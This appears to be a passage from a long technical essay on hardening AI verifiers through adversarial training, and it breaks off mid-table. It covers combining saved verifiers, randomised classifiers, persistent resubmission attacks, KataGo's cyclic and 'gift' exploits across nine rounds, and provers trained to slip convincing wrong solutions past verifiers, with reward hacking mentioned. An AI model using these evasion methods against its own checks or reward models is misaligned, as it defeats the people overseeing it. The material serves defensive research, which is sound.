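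A developer running such a test must decide how many attackers to train. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences and attacked them with 432 differently tuned versions of one attack method. Settings that worked against one defence often failed against another, so an attacker tuned on last round's defender may make the new defender look safer than it is. The study therefore tested each defended agent against 1,296 attackers of that type, 600 of a second and 432 of a third. Earlier work had used between 30 and 216. The study recommends reporting the defender's worst result, or its average against the worst few per cent of attackers, because an average over all attackers would mostly reflect those that had failed to learn.

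## Can a single deployed verifier play a mixed strategy?

The guarantees from Robinson's theorem, the regret bounds and double oracle apply to a mixture of saved verifiers, but a developer usually ships one network. The developer could keep the saved verifiers and draw one at random for each query, train a new network to imitate the mixture, combine the saved verifiers' scores, or average their weights. These methods can differ so much that, on the same set of attacks, one catches all of them and another catches none.

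### Drawing at random, voting and vetoing

Suppose a developer of the three-patch game has saved three verifiers, each detecting one exploit and missing the other two. Every attack uses a single exploit. Each verifier also wrongly rejects 2% of correct solutions, and these errors are independent across the three verifiers.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one verifier at random | 1/3 | 2% |
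| Reject if any verifier objects | All | 5.9% |
| Reject if at least two object | None | 0.12% |
| Reject only if all three object | None | 0.0008% |

The majority vote catches no exploits because each exploit gets past two of the three verifiers. Giving each verifier a veto catches every exploit but nearly triples the false alarm rate. That rate would stay at 2% if the verifiers all rejected the same correct solutions.

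In each column, the figure for the random draw is the average of the three figures below it, because drawing a verifier at random has the same effect as drawing a voting rule at random. If one of the three verifiers objects to a solution, only one of the three voting rules rejects it, so either kind of draw rejects it a third of the time. This also holds under attack, because the solution that the fewest verifiers object to is the best attack on all three rules.

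Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used this relation to prove their result about thresholds. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so at least one voting rule makes no more errors than the random draw. With $M$ equally likely verifiers, there are only $M$ rules to compare.

The best rule depends on how common attacks are. If 20% of submissions are attacks, the veto misjudges 4.7% of submissions and the random draw misjudges 14.9%. If only 1% are attacks, the veto misjudges 5.8%, mostly through false alarms, compared with 2.6% for the random draw and 1.0% for the rule that requires all three to object. That last rule lets every attack through, so a developer who fears attacks more than false alarms should give missed attacks more weight when choosing a rule.

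### Training one network to imitate the mixture

Instead of storing every saved model, a developer can train a network to copy their average behaviour. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, did this with neural fictitious self-play. Each player has two networks. The first uses reinforcement learning to learn a best response to the opponents' average play, and the second learns to imitate only the actions the first has chosen over the course of training. During training, the player follows the first network 10% of the time and the second otherwise.

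In a game with several moves, the imitating network should not weight all the saved policies equally at every decision, because some of them rarely get there. If $\lambda_k$ is the weight of saved policy $k$, $x_k(s)$ is the probability that its own earlier choices allow situation $s$ to arise, and $\pi_k(s,a)$ is the probability that it then takes action $a$, the correct average is

$$\sigma(s,a) = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, x_k(s)\, \pi_k(s,a)}{\sum_k \lambda_k\, x_k(s)} .$$

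Suppose two poker policies have equal weight. One reaches a certain situation in 80% of games and then always raises, while the other reaches it in 20% and always folds. In that situation, the average policy should raise with probability 0.8, not the 0.5 that a simple average would give. Sampling whole games produces the right proportions automatically. This weighting problem arises for a verifier that first asks the prover questions, but not for one that only gives a single verdict, since every saved verifier then reaches the same decision point.

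The memory also has to represent the whole history. Heinrich and Silver used reservoir sampling, which gives every past action the same chance of being in a memory of fixed size. When they kept only the most recent actions, training diverged. This may be because, as in rock-paper-scissors, the players' runs of one choice keep getting longer, so a fixed window eventually contains only that choice. With reservoir sampling, the method approached an equilibrium in Leduc poker, and larger networks did better. In limit Texas hold'em, it came close to the best programs of the time, which relied on expert knowledge of poker.

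A verifier trained to imitate the three saved verifiers perfectly would reject each exploit with probability 1/3. If the developer deploys it in the usual way, by taking the likelier answer, it will accept every exploit and do no better than the majority vote. To play the mixed strategy, it must sample each verdict from its probabilities.

One network can also choose among strategies if it takes a random number as an extra input. The StarCraft program AlphaStar did roughly this, drawing an opening plan from a distribution based on human games and then playing accordingly. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a large class of games, a single pair of neural networks can achieve an approximate equilibrium. The proof first shows that a fairly small mixture of networks comes close to the equilibrium, and then that one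 larger network can reproduce the mixture. The equilibrium is between players of limited capacity, so a bigger attacker may still beat the defender.

### Averaging scores

Most verifiers output a score before they accept or reject, and the developer can average these scores. If the loss is convex in the score, averaging is at least as good as drawing a verifier at random. Let $s_k$ be the probability that verifier $k$ assigns to the correct verdict and $\lambda_k$ its weight. The usual training loss is $-\log s$, and Jensen's inequality gives

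$$-\log\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k s_k\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k \lambda_k \big(-\log s_k\big) .$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged score, and the right side is the expected loss of the random draw. The inequality holds for every input, including the one the attacker finds most damaging. Gidel and colleagues use the same property to analyze image generators, where the defender is a network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

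Suppose the solution contains exploit 1. The verifier that recognises it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the solution being wrong, and the other two each assign 0.1. Drawing one verifier at random gives an expected loss of 1.57. Averaging the three scores gives 0.37, which has a loss of 1.00, so the averaged verifier is better by this measure.

But a verifier that rejects only when the score exceeds 0.5 would accept this solution every time, whereas the random draw would reject it a third of the time. The loss for an accept-or-reject decision jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold, so it is not convex and Jensen's inequality does not apply. Averaging can therefore do better or worse than the random draw. If the verifier that recognises the exploit gives 0.99 and the other two give 0.3, the average is 0.53 and the combined verifier always rejects. A developer should therefore set the threshold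 after combining the scores, using both attacks and correct solutions. In the example with the average of 0.37, a threshold of 0.3 would catch the exploit.

During training, the prover's reward is often the verifier's score. The average score across the saved verifiers is then exactly the expected reward from drawing one at random. Using the average as the reward trains the prover against the same mixture with less noise, but requires running every saved verifier on every solution.

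None of these methods helps with a weakness that all the verifiers share. The same problem arises with reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The language model can learn to raise its score without producing better output, which is called reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

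### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights of saved verifiers gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of them. But a network's behaviour is not linear in its weights. Gidel and colleagues distinguish the payoff as a function of the weights from the payoff as a function of what the networks compute. In many games, only the second has the convex structure that the minimax theorem requires.

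As with the two-weight network described earlier, averaging two verifiers that behave identically can produce one that doesn't work. Suppose each has two hidden units that detect exploits, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the solution contains the corresponding exploit and 0 otherwise. The first verifier's units compute

$$\max(0,\, x_1 - 0.5) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\, x_2 - 0.5),$$

and it rejects a solution if either is positive. The second verifier learned the same two units in the opposite order. After averaging, both units compute $\max(0,\, 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5)$, which is zero if the solution contains only one exploit. Each original verifier catches both exploits, but their average misses either one on its own.

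Averaging weights works better when the networks have similar weights, because the score is then roughly linear in the weights and the result is close to averaging the scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which averaging the weights of reward models trained under different conditions made them more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers all start from the same original weights, which makes averaging more plausible for them than for networks trained from separate starting points. Even then, weight averaging can at best approximate the averaged score, so it has the same problem at the threshold.

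### The dispute over randomised classifiers

Research on image classifiers has tested whether the random draw improves accuracy under attack. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues used their theory to build a mixture of two classifiers. They adversarially trained the first, then trained the second on attacks against the first, so that an attack on one should fail on the other. They deployed the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained classifier alone.

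Meunier and colleagues strengthened the theoretical case with their proof that approximate mixed equilibria exist, which lets the attacker randomise too.

The experimental gain disappeared under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the standard attack is badly suited to mixtures because it is designed to raise the average loss of all the classifiers. Suppose moving an image 1 unit to the right fools one classifier, moving it 1 unit up fools the other, and the attacker may move it at most 1.2 units. Moving straight right succeeds half the time against an equal mixture. The standard attack can instead follow the average of the two directions, going 0.85 units right and 0.85 units up, which fools neither.

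Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't make the mixture more accurate. They rebuilt the mixture with a small network called ResNet-20 and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier alone | Standard | 45.7% |
| Mixture of two | Standard | 61.1% |
| Mixture of two | Dbouk and Shanbhag's | 40.7% |

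The mixture was also worse than the single classifier with the other four network designs and on the other three image sets tested. Restarting the standard attack from ten random points did not reveal the problem, because the restarts made the attack slightly weaker.

They also tested three networks trained to have different weaknesses, which is close to the three-patch game. Each network was about 87% accurate against attacks made for the others and failed completely against its own. If every attack could fool only one network, choosing a network at random would give an accuracy of about two thirds. The new attack cut accuracy to 14.9%, so a single change to an image could often fool several networks at once. Testing each saved attack against each saved defender would not have shown this.

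Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under attack. Let $r$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. Mixing beats the better classifier only if

$$r > |\eta_1 - \eta_2| ,$$

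and the best mixture is then always half and half, with an error rate of $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - r)/2$. Two classifiers with error rates of 50% and an $r$ of 20% would give a mixture with an error rate of 40%.

Pinot and colleagues' second classifier had no robustness of its own, so its error rate under attack was 100% ($\eta_2 = 1$), compared with 54.3% for the first. The error rate of a mixture of two classifiers is at least the smaller of their two rates or half the larger, whichever is lower. Here that bound is 50%, so no mixture could have been more than 50% accurate under attack, and the 61.1% accuracy must have been measured with an attack that missed some of the mixture's errors. A developer who mixes verifiers should therefore make them about equally robust, and training a defender only on the latest attack may not achieve this.

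Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain why the theoretical results seemed to conflict. Proofs that a deterministic classifier is good enough usually cover every possible classifier, while developers choose from a limited family. Randomising cannot help if, for any two verifiers in the family, the family also contains one that rejects whatever either rejects and one that rejects only what both reject. The three saved verifiers do not form such a family on their own, but they do once the voting rules are added.

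Penalties for attacking also matter. Pinot and colleagues proved their theorem for an attacker who is penalized for changing an input, while the threshold result assumes no penalty. Suppose each attempt carries a penalty of 0.7 times the value of a success. Against the random draw, each exploit gets through two times in three, so the expected gain is smaller than the penalty and the exploit is not worth trying. A deterministic verifier stops a given exploit either every time or never, so any exploit it misses is still worth trying. Randomness can therefore deter a penalized attacker even when it would not reduce the damage from attacks that carry no penalty.

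With more than two possible verdicts, randomness can help even if the attacker faces no penalty for attacking. Suppose a verifier gives three grades and there is one solution of each grade. The attacker can rewrite any two of the solutions into the same ambiguous text, but not all three, so there are three ambiguous texts. A deterministic verifier must give each text one grade. It protects a solution only if it gives that solution's grade to both of the ambiguous texts the solution can become. It can do that for only one solution, so it gets the other two wrong. A verifier that flips a coin between the two possible grades for each text gets half of the solutions wrong on average. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identified three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help.

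The remaining argument for a random draw is that it takes less computation, since it runs one network per query while a vote runs all of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that the best deterministic ensembles require extra computation of four to five times that of a single network. Their random mixtures, trained with a new method, were about as robust as those ensembles and used a fraction of the computation.

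### What happens when the attacker tries again

All these error rates are for one attempt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who can resubmit the same input and needs to succeed only once, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a randomised defence is right with probability $p$ each time, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. The random draw in the three-patch game stops an exploit a third of the time, so an attacker has a 99.6% chance of getting through in five tries. Even a randomised verifier that catches 99% of attempts is more likely than not to fail within 69 tries. Resubmitting a rejected solution doesn't help against a deterministic verifier, because it will reject that solution every time.

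Repetition matters less in training, where the prover's reward is averaged over many draws. It also matters less if each rejection carries a heavy penalty. For example, an attacker who loses access after one rejection would get only two solutions past the random draw on average.

The developer can make the choice of verifier depend on the text, so that resubmitting the same solution gets the same verdict. However, the attacker could then reword the solution slightly to get a new draw. The developer can instead draw several verifiers at random in advance and combine their verdicts. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, with enough draws, the resulting deterministic classifier has a loss under attack close to that of the original randomized one.

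Lucas and colleagues tested how much robustness three randomised defences lose when their random choices are fixed. One, randomised smoothing, adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. With about five or more copies, fixing the noise did not change its accuracy against a strong attack. Against repeated attempts, the fixed version did better even when each vote used 100 copies. The second defence did about as well with fixed noise as with random noise.

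The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when it used the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and using three restored it to 88%. Most of the protection therefore came from cleaning the image, but some unpredictability helped.

A random verdict may also be unacceptable to the people it affects, because identical submissions can get different verdicts. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that randomised classifiers can be harder to game but notes that existing regulations may limit their use in some areas.

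### Who moves first, and what each side sees

The value of a random draw depends on what the attacker knows. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm and the odds but not the outcome of the draw. Randomising then lowers the worst-case loss if several functions are equally good and no input defeats them all. If the attacker can tell which of the three verifiers will judge the solution, it can choose an exploit which that verifier misses, and the catch rate falls from 1/3 to 0.

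In the three-patch game's payoff table, the defender chooses a patch before the attack arrives. A real verifier reads the solution before it answers, so it can run all three saved networks on it and use the veto. Apart from its false alarms, the veto is the fourth row that raised the game's value from 1/3 to 1.

For any fixed mix of attacks, the verifier always has a best reply that is deterministic. Having read solution $x$, it should reject if

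$$P(\text{wrong} \mid x)\, c_{\text{accept}} \;>\; P(\text{correct} \mid x)\, c_{\text{reject}} ,$$

where $c_{\text{accept}}$ is the cost of accepting a wrong solution and $c_{\text{reject}}$ the cost of rejecting a correct one. Randomness could only make it choose the worse option some of the time. In mathematics, the text itself determines whether a proof is correct, so a verifier with unlimited capacity would need no mixture against any attacker.

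Mixing becomes useful when the verifier's capacity is too limited for any single network to recognise every exploit, or when the verifier lacks some information. For example, if it sees only a prover's report that its program passed a test, true and false reports can look the same. Poker players mix for a similar reason, because opponents can bluff a player who always folds to a large bet and can bet their strong hands heavily against one who always calls.

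The attacker, by contrast, needs randomness only if it must act before seeing the defender. In Meunier and colleagues' example on the line, if the attacker always moves the middle points to the right, a defender who knows this can cut its error from 3/4 to 1/2 by choosing the better of the two classifiers. If the attacker moves them left or right by coin flip, the error stays at 3/4.

A deployed verifier has to commit to its weights before attackers train against it, so the developer faces a Stackelberg problem. If $L_V$ and $L_P$ are the losses of the verifier $v$ and the prover $p$, the developer wants

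$$v^\star \in \arg\min_v L_V\big(v,\, p^\star(v)\big), \qquad p^\star(v) \in \arg\min_p L_P(v, p) .$$

The prover's reply $p^\star(v)$ changes with the verifier, so a verifier that commits first must be chosen with that reply in mind. Alternating training instead improves the verifier against existing provers, so the verifier is a follower in training, although it will be the leader once deployed. Balcan and colleagues could solve the leader's problem directly only because they had a formula for the attacker's reply.

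Anil and colleagues worked out which orders of play lead to a good verifier. They call a verifier complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Their prover argues for "yes" whatever the right answer is.

| Order of play | Is every complete and sound pair an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
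|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before seeing the problem, then the prover chooses | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the problem | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, before either sees the problem | No | No | The prover sends no useful information |
| Verifier chooses after seeing the problem | No | No | The verifier gives the known answer without checking anything |

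When the prover commits first, the verifier can learn how far to trust each of its messages. Suppose half of the claims are true. If the verifier can tell from the messages which ones, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for true claims and 0.01 for false ones, and the prover's average log loss is about 2.3. If it can't tell, it can only answer 0.5 each time, and the prover's loss is 0.69, so the prover does better by being uninformative.

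When the verifier commits first, an unreliable verifier cannot be part of an equilibrium. If it switched to a complete and sound strategy, the prover would respond with valid arguments for the true claims, and the verifier's loss would fall. Kirchner and colleagues proved the same equivalence between equilibrium and reliability for their game with helpful and sneaky provers, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends it to approximate equilibria and to games with more than one prover.

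The argument assumes that a complete and sound verifier exists among those the developer could train. This may be false when a small network judges a much larger prover. It is false in the three-patch game without its fourth row, where the best single verifier that commits first catches nothing. A developer without such a verifier gains more from letting any saved verifier veto than from changing the order of training, provided the false alarms are tolerable and no attack gets past all of them.

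## What did nine rounds of attack and defence do to a superhuman Go program?

Go should be a good setting for hardening an AI system because the game is zero-sum, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any human. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Tseng and colleagues put it through nine rounds of attack and defence.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure search effort in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. One KataGo network from late 2023 needs only 64 visits to surpass the highest rating any human has reached.

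### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could not see the network's weights, but they could query it to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and trained a new attacker.

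The new attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the program repeatedly misses the chance and still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after the ring is lost.

This cyclic attack, trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but the attacker is otherwise such a terrible player that amateurs beat it. Wang and colleagues present this loop as evidence against Czarnecki and colleagues' idea that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. But the loop connects players of very different skill, so Go could still be mostly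 transitive among strong conventional players.

People can use the attack too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 2022, and that the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art have a similar weakness.

### How the nine rounds worked

Tseng and colleagues started from a June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they first fine-tuned the previous defender. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. Games against the attacker supplied only about a tenth of the training data, because the network learns from both sides' moves in self-play. In preliminary tests, playing at least 20% of games against the attacker often weakened ordinary play, while 5% or less slowed the defender's progress against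 the attack. They stopped training once the defender's win rate levelled off and chose a checkpoint by hand.

They then froze the defender and fine-tuned the previous attacker against it. They gave the defender very little search at first and doubled its visits whenever the attacker's win rate reached a threshold, usually 75%. Training stopped when the attacker won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its compute budget.

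### An arms race over one kind of exploit

The researchers then played every saved attacker against every saved defender. At 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95% of games. With 16 or more visits, it typically beat all the earlier attackers as well. Most attackers, in turn, beat the defender they had trained against and the ones before it, so the overall pattern was an arms race.

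Each defender played only the newest attacker, but it learned from a window of 68 million stored training examples, large enough to include games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it probably helped the defenders keep beating old attackers. In effect, the defenders trained against the whole history of attackers, with newer games added each round, so the result is weak evidence about a loop that discards its old data.

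The attackers trained for much longer, and during each new round all of the previous round's games dropped out of their window of training data. They still beat the older defenders, which suggests that a new attack tends to work on earlier defenders whether or not the attacker's training data still includes games against them.

All nine attackers used a ring. The second built a very large group inside it. The fourth to sixth claimed their own territory and let KataGo cut off a small group at its edge. The ninth made a compact diamond, which KataGo enclosed in a square. A human who can stop one of these variations can almost certainly stop the others, but KataGo had to learn them separately.

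### What the final defender lost to

The ninth defender beat the first eight attackers, but not the ninth. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers against the ninth defender, without using any of the intermediate defenders. One started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the ring, and the other from the finished version. The table shows how often each attacker won, where the researchers reported it.

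| Attacker | Training compute, as a share of the defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, from the early version | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| New, from the finished version | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The attacker that started without the ring found it again. After about 500 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), this attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to exploit the unhardened KataGo.

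Hardening did help when the defender searched more. The original attacker won 97% of games against unhardened KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the two new attackers won 4% and 5% against the hardened version. But hardening also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The ninth attacker won 59% of games against the defender at 4,096 visits. If the researchers had tested only the new attackers at that setting, they could have concluded that the defender was about 95% reliable. Like the new attackers, the ninth had never trained against more than 512 visits, but its attack happened to carry over to deeper search while theirs did not. More training might have produced the same result for the new attackers, but nobody can tell from their learning curves, because the original attacker made little progress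 for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The defender's total compute of about 28,300 GPU-days includes 21,700 for the original KataGo, as well as the training of all the attackers used to harden it. The ninth attacker's total of about 7,300 includes the original attacker and all nine rounds of attack training. The last round of attack training alone took about 1,000 GPU-days, under 4% of the defender's total, but an outsider would not have had the eighth attacker to start from.

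### Why some attackers stalled

Attack training cost far more than defence training in every round.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

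In total, the attackers took about 5,100 GPU-days, roughly 18 times the defenders' 282. Some of the attackers' compute was wasted. In round 4, the researchers used about 420 GPU-days to practise against partly trained defenders, and later decided that they could have started with the finished defender using very little search.

The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds would have seen a defender that beat every saved attacker and a new attacker that could not break it. This was probably false convergence, because the ninth attacker beat all the defenders, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the stalled attackers kept refining the first approach that partly worked. The attackers in rounds 6 and 8 also had short training runs. The three defenders may still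 have been harder to learn to beat, even though a successful attack existed.

The defenders in rounds 6, 7 and 9 trained against the three weak attackers, whose own training had stalled, and the researchers doubt that these defenders learned much from those rounds. The last attacker that the final defender trained against was one of the weakest in the series.

Tseng and colleagues tested the defenders against a cyclic attacker that none of them had faced, trained on a different KataGo network. The defenders got steadily better against it up to round 4 and then stopped improving, so the early rounds gave some protection against an unseen attacker. The later rounds may have added nothing because the attackers had stalled or because the defenders had already learned whatever would help against a new attacker, but the experiment can't show which.

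### Hand-written positions and a transformer

KataGo's creator, David Wu, tried a defence that needed less compute. *Early adversarial training* explains that since December 2022, KataGo's official training has started a small share of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way, at first about one in a thousand and later a few in a thousand. By December 2023, the program no longer lost to the original attacker.

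New attackers still beat it. One used another variant of the ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another found an unrelated "gift" attack, which won 91% at 512 visits. The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where it needs to recapture but can't, because a rule forbids repeating earlier board positions. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May, the ring variant's win rate had fallen to 3% and the gift attack's to zero. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic attacker for 293 GPU-days, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Two rounds of training with hand-written positions therefore left KataGo vulnerable to a new attacker, much as nine automated rounds had.

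The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. All the Go programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas. Such a network might evaluate whether a group is safe using a local rule that fails when the group loops back on itself. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. It reached roughly the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits.

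The original attacker, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training this attacker took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer, but most of that went into the original attacker. The transformer also became more vulnerable as it got stronger during training. Pelrine beat it by hand. Using the newest version of the ring, he needed only three attempts to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits.

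These tests cover KataGo networks up to May 2024. In the summer of 2026, KataGo released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they analyse positions much better at the same search effort and misread complicated fights less often. This improvement is in ordinary play, and the earlier transformer's results are a reason not to assume that the new networks resist a trained attacker.

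Other recent news is weaker evidence. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) says that former world champion Ke Jie told a livestream audience in August 2026 that humans can beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This sounds like the same kind of weakness, but his remark does not establish which versions still have it. Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 victory over KataGo in July was different. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes him winning the second game through solid conventional play, with a two-stone head start and KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move.

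### Would more rounds or a population work?

Tseng and colleagues attribute the failures to two gaps. The first is in generalisation, since KataGo can learn to stop one ring without learning what makes rings dangerous. On an 11-by-11 board, they built a position that Black was winning, but the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they moved one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%.

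The second gap is diversity. KataGo's self-play opponent reasons exactly as it does, so rings rarely come up. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer adds that rings vary in a huge number of ways, including their size, the empty space they enclose, the safety of the group inside, and how many moves each side needs to capture the other. Training doesn't push an attacker that has found one or two flaws to find more, so each round reveals only a small part of the problem.

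How much this matters depends on how far each repair generalises. Suppose rings had ten yes-or-no features and each round fixed just one of the 1,024 combinations. If each round used as much compute as the average of the nine attack rounds, fixing them all would take about 580,000 GPU-days, about 27 times the compute used to train the original KataGo. The real situation is better because repairs carry over to some extent. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo won only 5% against the ninth defender, which had never trained against it.

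The argument for continuing is that defending against a known attack takes little compute. All nine rounds of defence together used 1.3% as much as the original KataGo's training. If researchers could find varied attacks with a fraction of the compute now needed, a defender could learn from hundreds of them, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might make a Go program fully robust. The gift attack suggests that the collection would need to include attacks that don't rely on rings of stones.

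They also suggest PSRO, which might find such attacks and train the defender to resist them. Changing only the weights on the saved attackers would probably achieve little. The ninth attacker beat every saved defender, so the restricted equilibrium would put most of its weight on that attacker, much as in the bigger-number game. PSRO would have more to offer if each round added several attackers that had found different flaws, but that would multiply the compute for training attackers, which is already 18 times as high. Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag experiment also suggests that enlarging the population can increase compute much faster than robustness.

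## Do verifiers trained against deceptive provers harden round by round?

Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became harder to fool over about five rounds, but the gains depended on verifier size and on how the researchers rewarded the provers. Their rounds are easier to compare than those of the Go experiment, where each attacker continued from the one before. Kirchner's team restarted both models each round and gave the verifier the same amount of training, so only the verifier's training data changed. If a fresh prover takes longer to fool a later verifier, it is probably because of what that verifier learned from the extra attacks.

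The provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family of language models. The verifiers' pretraining compute ranged from 1/10,000 of the prover's to the same amount. The small verifiers stand in for people, who may have to check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to the usual grade-school set so that a shortage of problems wouldn't limit training.

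They tried three rewards for the prover. Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier's scores for them average zero. The rewards are then as follows.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed reward | Correctness-gated reward | Score-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, convincing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct, convincing | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
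| Correct, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

With the signed reward, used in the main runs, the sneaky prover gains nothing from a wrong solution unless the solution is convincing. With the correctness-gated reward, even an unconvincing wrong solution gets a higher reward than a correct one, so the prover can learn to produce wrong solutions first and make them convincing later. The score-only reward doesn't depend on roles or correctness, so training with it is much like ordinary training against a reward model.

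### Half of fictitious play

In this loop, the verifier's training resembles fictitious play because the verifier learns from all earlier rounds with equal weight, but each new prover trains only against the current verifier.

This difference can leave a weakness undiscovered. In the three-patch game, suppose the defender always patches the exploit used most often so far, while the attacker replies only to the current patch. Both break ties by choosing the lowest number. The attacker starts with exploit 1, then uses 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, because one of the first two exploits always beats the current patch. The defender never faces exploit 3, so it never trains patch 3. In ordinary fictitious play, the attacker turned to exploit 3 at the fifth step because it was responding to all the earlier patches, none of which stopped that exploit.

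A defender that can hold several patches does better under the same rule. It keeps patch 1 because exploit 1 is still in its data, and it adds patch 2, which forces the attacker to try exploit 3. Whether a one-sided memory is enough therefore depends partly on the defender's capacity.

The loop also differs from fictitious play because the researchers attacked individual verifiers, whereas Robinson's theorem is about the average of all the defenders. And because the main runs stop once the sneaky solutions score as well as the helpful ones, the prover may still be far from the best response that fictitious play requires.

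### How long the attackers needed

In the main runs, the sneaky prover needed more training steps each round to find wrong solutions that scored well. This might have been because the helpful and sneaky provers are one network with two prompts, and training it in one role can interfere with the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers only in the sneaky role, using each of the three rewards, against verifiers from five rounds.

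An attacker with the signed or gated reward counted as successful once 95% of its solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. A score-only attacker counted as successful if training against the verifier's score pushed its accuracy below 20%. The attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, but the results varied greatly with the verifier's size.

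| Verifier's compute, relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept working until round 4 |
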